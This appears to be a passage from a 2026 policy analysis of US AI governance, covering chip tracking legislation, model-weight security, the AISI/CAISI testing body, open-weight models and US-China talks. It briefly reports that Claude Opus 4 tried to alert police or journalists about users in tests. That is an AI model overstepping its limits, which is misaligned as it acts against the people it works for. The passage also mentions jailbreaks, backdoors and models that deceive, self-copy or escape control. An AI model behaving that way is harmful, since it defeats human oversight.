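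Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill to require such checks, says Nvidia was less doubtful in private. In an MIT Technology Review interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. This is one supporter's memory of private conversations. It is plausible, given what the chips can already do, but it doesn't show that Nvidia could build a check that smugglers can't defeat.

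The objection about trust is harder to answer with engineering. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. It fears that customers elsewhere will also become suspicious and buy from Huawei, which would undercut the effort to spread American AI abroad.

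A timing check needs neither a kill switch nor access to a customer's data. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring them. A foreign government could also reasonably worry more about the next check than this one, because Washington would have shown that it can order software changes to chips already sold. Still, China made its accusation before any such requirement existed, so leaving the check out would not end the suspicion.

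### The Chip Security Act

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to "explore" location verification with industry and other parts of the government. IAPS researchers welcomed this and suggested a trial with Nvidia in high-risk countries, but warned that BIS would need more money to act on the results.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, had already introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The bill would give companies 180 days to add "chip security mechanisms" to controlled chips and require them to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Critics called the deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters answered that Nvidia's processors already contained the necessary keys.

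The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", and lets the department accept periodic audits instead of a technical check. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text does not require inspectors to arrive unannounced. The Malaysian case suggests this is a serious gap. Newsroom America lists company attestations as another option, which would be even weaker than audits if the company was a front. The law could produce a strong verification system or mostly paperwork, depending on which methods the Commerce Department chooses.

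By November, congressional leaders were considering adding the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his backing as the last approval the measures needed to be included. The defence bill's final text was not yet public on 4 December. Agreement at this stage is a good sign for the chip bill but not a guarantee. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to get a different chip measure removed from the annual defence bill.

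### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme. The company will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software to show where their processors are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). A new head of compliance will report to Huang and the board.

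This is a big change for the company. In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The new requirement also makes it harder for the industry to argue that tracking isn't feasible, at least in large data centres whose operators cooperate.

It targets the right kind of buyer, since fake or complicit cloud companies are the second smuggling route in the CNAS model and Megaspeed is a cloud provider. But it doesn't cover other buyers, such as the universities through which C4ADS traced restricted chips into China. Nvidia also sells the chips it will track, so if a large customer's chips go missing, it may have to report the customer and lose the business. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would remove that conflict of interest.

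## What did CNAS want the government to do to secure and test advanced AI?

Export controls are less effective against a rival that steals a finished model than against one that has to train its own. In January 2025, CNAS warned that building American data centres would "prove futile" if adversaries could steal the results. That is slightly overstated, since a thief would still need chips to run the model for many users and to train a successor. But a spy agency could do a lot of damage with a stolen model and fairly few chips.

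### Protecting model weights

CNAS's March response argues, in a passage that Just Security quotes, that companies are "neither equipped nor incentivized" to hold off skilled state hackers. A lab pays for its own security, and strict security slows its engineers down, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of the country. Labs also know less than intelligence agencies about who is trying to break in. CNAS wanted the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and in defending sensitive networks, to start working with leading labs and data centres immediately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would work with industry to develop security standards for model weights.

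In January, CNAS had also wanted government agencies to verify that the protections were in place. It cited Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hack of major American telecoms companies, as an example of the threat labs faced. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described another, similarly bleak 2025 study, which its authors had circulated inside the White House.

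Moving AI companies onto government sites would not solve the problem by itself. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that national laboratories have less restricted networks alongside their classified ones. Hackers who targeted commercial AI there could also learn something about nuclear work.

The AI Action Plan told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect their technology. Egan welcomed this in CNAS's comments on the plan, but wanted data centre owners to get help too and thought mandatory requirements might eventually be necessary. No public evidence from 2026 suggests that the government has gone that far, though the NSA may be doing more in private. In June, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) was still calling for a federal framework for data centre security. In August,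 *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, added that the government did not formally recognise AI as critical infrastructure, a status that brings information sharing and protection standards.

### Why the government needed its own experts

CNAS wanted AISI to be a "hub of AI expertise" for the whole federal government. AISI would test the most advanced models for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It would work with the security agencies, which hold the relevant secrets. CNAS also asked the administration to keep implementing Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which connected classified and unclassified work.

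*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, makes the fullest case for the hub. They call AI risk "a public problem in private hands", because companies understand the models but the government understands the threats. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, since a lab's staff generally can't see the classified information they would need to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, since early 2024.

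Biology is less secret, but models' progress in it shows how quickly the government may need an answer. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot advanced laboratory work with viruses. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, did better than 43% of experts. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94%, although most virologists in a survey had expected no model to beat a top team until after 2030. A high score doesn't prove that a novice with the model could make a virus, since laboratory work also takes practical skill. Biodefence specialists can judge better than a software company how much the need for that skill reduces the risk.

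Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic reported that when test prompts encouraged Claude Opus 4 to take initiative, it often tried to alert police or journalists to serious misconduct by users. Critics attacked the company, but several competing models sometimes did the same in later tests. According to Egan and colleagues, one developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on weapons tests because of possible liability and regulation.

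CNAS's best argument for testing applies even if the government restricts nothing. Once a leading model can do something, cheaper and freely available models can usually do it soon after. Test results therefore give hospitals, power companies and biodefence agencies some warning of what they will soon face from people using those models.

Like CNAS, many organizations wanted to keep AISI, including Anthropic and the Center for Data Innovation. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, wanted NIST's standards to cover weapons, but also privacy, discrimination and whether systems work at all. A hub built around national security could easily neglect these other problems, which already affect many people.

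### Reporting incidents

Tests before release can miss failures that appear only in use. CNAS proposed a central system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government could investigate them and improve its tests. It is unclear from the passage in Just Security whether companies would have to report. A voluntary system would tend to miss the incidents that companies find most embarrassing. Georgetown's CSET wanted mandatory reporting, but only for federal agencies' own sensitive uses of AI.

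The Action Plan concentrated on responding to incidents. It told agencies to add AI to the government's cybersecurity playbooks and encouraged them to share information about vulnerabilities. CNAS's Morgan Peirce called these steps "welcome but insufficient" and wanted government and industry to train together before a crisis. Egan and colleagues later asked for regular exercises and a formal review after each significant incident.

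California went further than the federal plan with Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025 and requires developers of frontier models to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services. Egan and colleagues saw some merit in the law but thought monitoring national security risks was the federal government's job.

### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). But the centre stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025).

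The Action Plan then gave CAISI much of the role CNAS had wanted for AISI. CAISI would lead tests of American models for weapons and cyber risks, and look for backdoors and censorship in foreign ones. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also has CAISI host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare testing methods. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were more expensive to use than leading American ones and easier to attack in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic said that CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

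Funding was a problem. Egan and colleagues estimated that CAISI received only $10 million to $20 million of NIST's 2025 budget, while the UK's institute was due to receive $88 million for 2026. They recommended giving CAISI $59.2 million a year. They describe this as less than 0.5% of American private investment in AI in 2024, but by their own figure of $109.1 billion for that investment, it is about 0.05%. Pay was also a problem. The best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's 2025 budget request paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares.

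CAISI's position weakened in 2026, even as Congress considered making it permanent. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months as director and that NIST's director took over temporarily.

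By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny office that had no permanent leader and no longer published its research, and whose staff reported to the White House. Some work continued through partners. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks it had made with the centre, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) by then called CAISSI.

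Reporting directly to the White House could give the testers more influence than they had inside NIST, but they could also lose the trust that CNAS was counting on. Companies shared models with AISI partly because it couldn't punish them, and they may share less if its findings go straight to officials who can. Without published research, outsiders also can't check whether politics has affected the results.

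### Open-weight models

Chilukuri and colleagues asked the government to keep assessing the risks of open-weight models and to be ready to protect the most sensitive capabilities. CNAS had been more specific in January, when it called for explicit legal authority to keep dangerous models from adversaries if technical safeguards fell short. Without that authority, an agency that tests models well may still have no legal way to stop a release.

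The main reason to want such a power in advance is that a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, though it can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards.

The case for open release is strong too. Small companies and researchers can adapt open models cheaply, and organisations with sensitive data can run them without sharing that data. CSET argued that countries which build on American open models will come to rely on American technology. CDT warned that restrictions would not improve public safety and would give leadership to foreign adversaries. Stanford HAI (2025), a university AI institute, put open innovation first among its four priorities for the plan.

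CNAS agreed with much of this. In January it called open-source technology "vital" and wanted oversight only of the models most likely to threaten national security. It knew of evidence that China was exploring military uses of American open models, but thought those models gave China no meaningful advantage over Chinese ones. CDT opposed restrictions "now", and CNAS wasn't asking for any yet. They disagreed about whether to prepare a power to impose them later, which the government might misuse or apply too widely.

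Legal power over American open model releases would be most useful if those models were well ahead of everyone else's. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (April 2024), Withers suggested that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap between the best closed models and comparable open ones. DeepSeek's R1, released nine months later, was evidence against this. By July 2025, Withers wrote that Chinese open models were beating American ones and that fixing this should be the priority for now. American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so restricting American releases would provide a limited delay at best.

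The Action Plan encourages open models and leaves whether to release weights "fundamentally up to the developer". Withers thought the plan still left room for restrictions later. But checking an open model for dangerous abilities is useful mainly before its release, so CNAS's position depends on the government getting access to models before then.

### Access before release

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let AISI test their models before release. Egan and colleagues thought these voluntary arrangements had worked so far but were uneven. Google and xAI did not mention sharing information with the government in their latest model documents. Egan and colleagues were also wary of acting too early. They thought the country would have missed important breakthroughs if it had paused training of models larger than GPT-4, as more than 1,000 technology leaders urged in 2023. So they asked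 officials to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and use it only if cooperation broke down. They also wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers.

One possible basis for such a plan was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Biden had used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on powerful models. Critics said he was stretching a defence law to regulate industry in peacetime, and Trump ended the requirement. The act's authorisation lapsed in September 2025.

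In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

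That conclusion is reasonable for the largest developers. No law requires them to apply for permission, but a company that has watched a competitor lose two products for almost three weeks has good reason to ask first. The arrangement is harder to predict than an ordinary licensing system. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). CNAS had asked for explicit authority in January 2025. The government turned out to have considerable power without it, at least over models that companies run themselves, but lacked the clear rules that explicit authority might have brought.

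Private auditors may do some of the checking. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies will choose auditors before they know the standards. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but unless they can see classified information, they will struggle with the weapons questions that led CNAS to want government testers.

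### Talks with China

The Biden administration's US-China AI Working Group met only twice, and CNAS thought it achieved little. In its March paper, CNAS proposed turning it into a group of technical experts who would discuss how to detect and respond to models that deceive people, try to copy themselves or escape human control. The group would avoid disputes over human rights and disinformation. Both governments have an interest in preventing such behaviour by models. But explaining how to detect it may reveal something about a country's own models, and CNAS wanted the talks to preserve the American lead.

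In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel is close to the practical cooperation CNAS had in mind. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.
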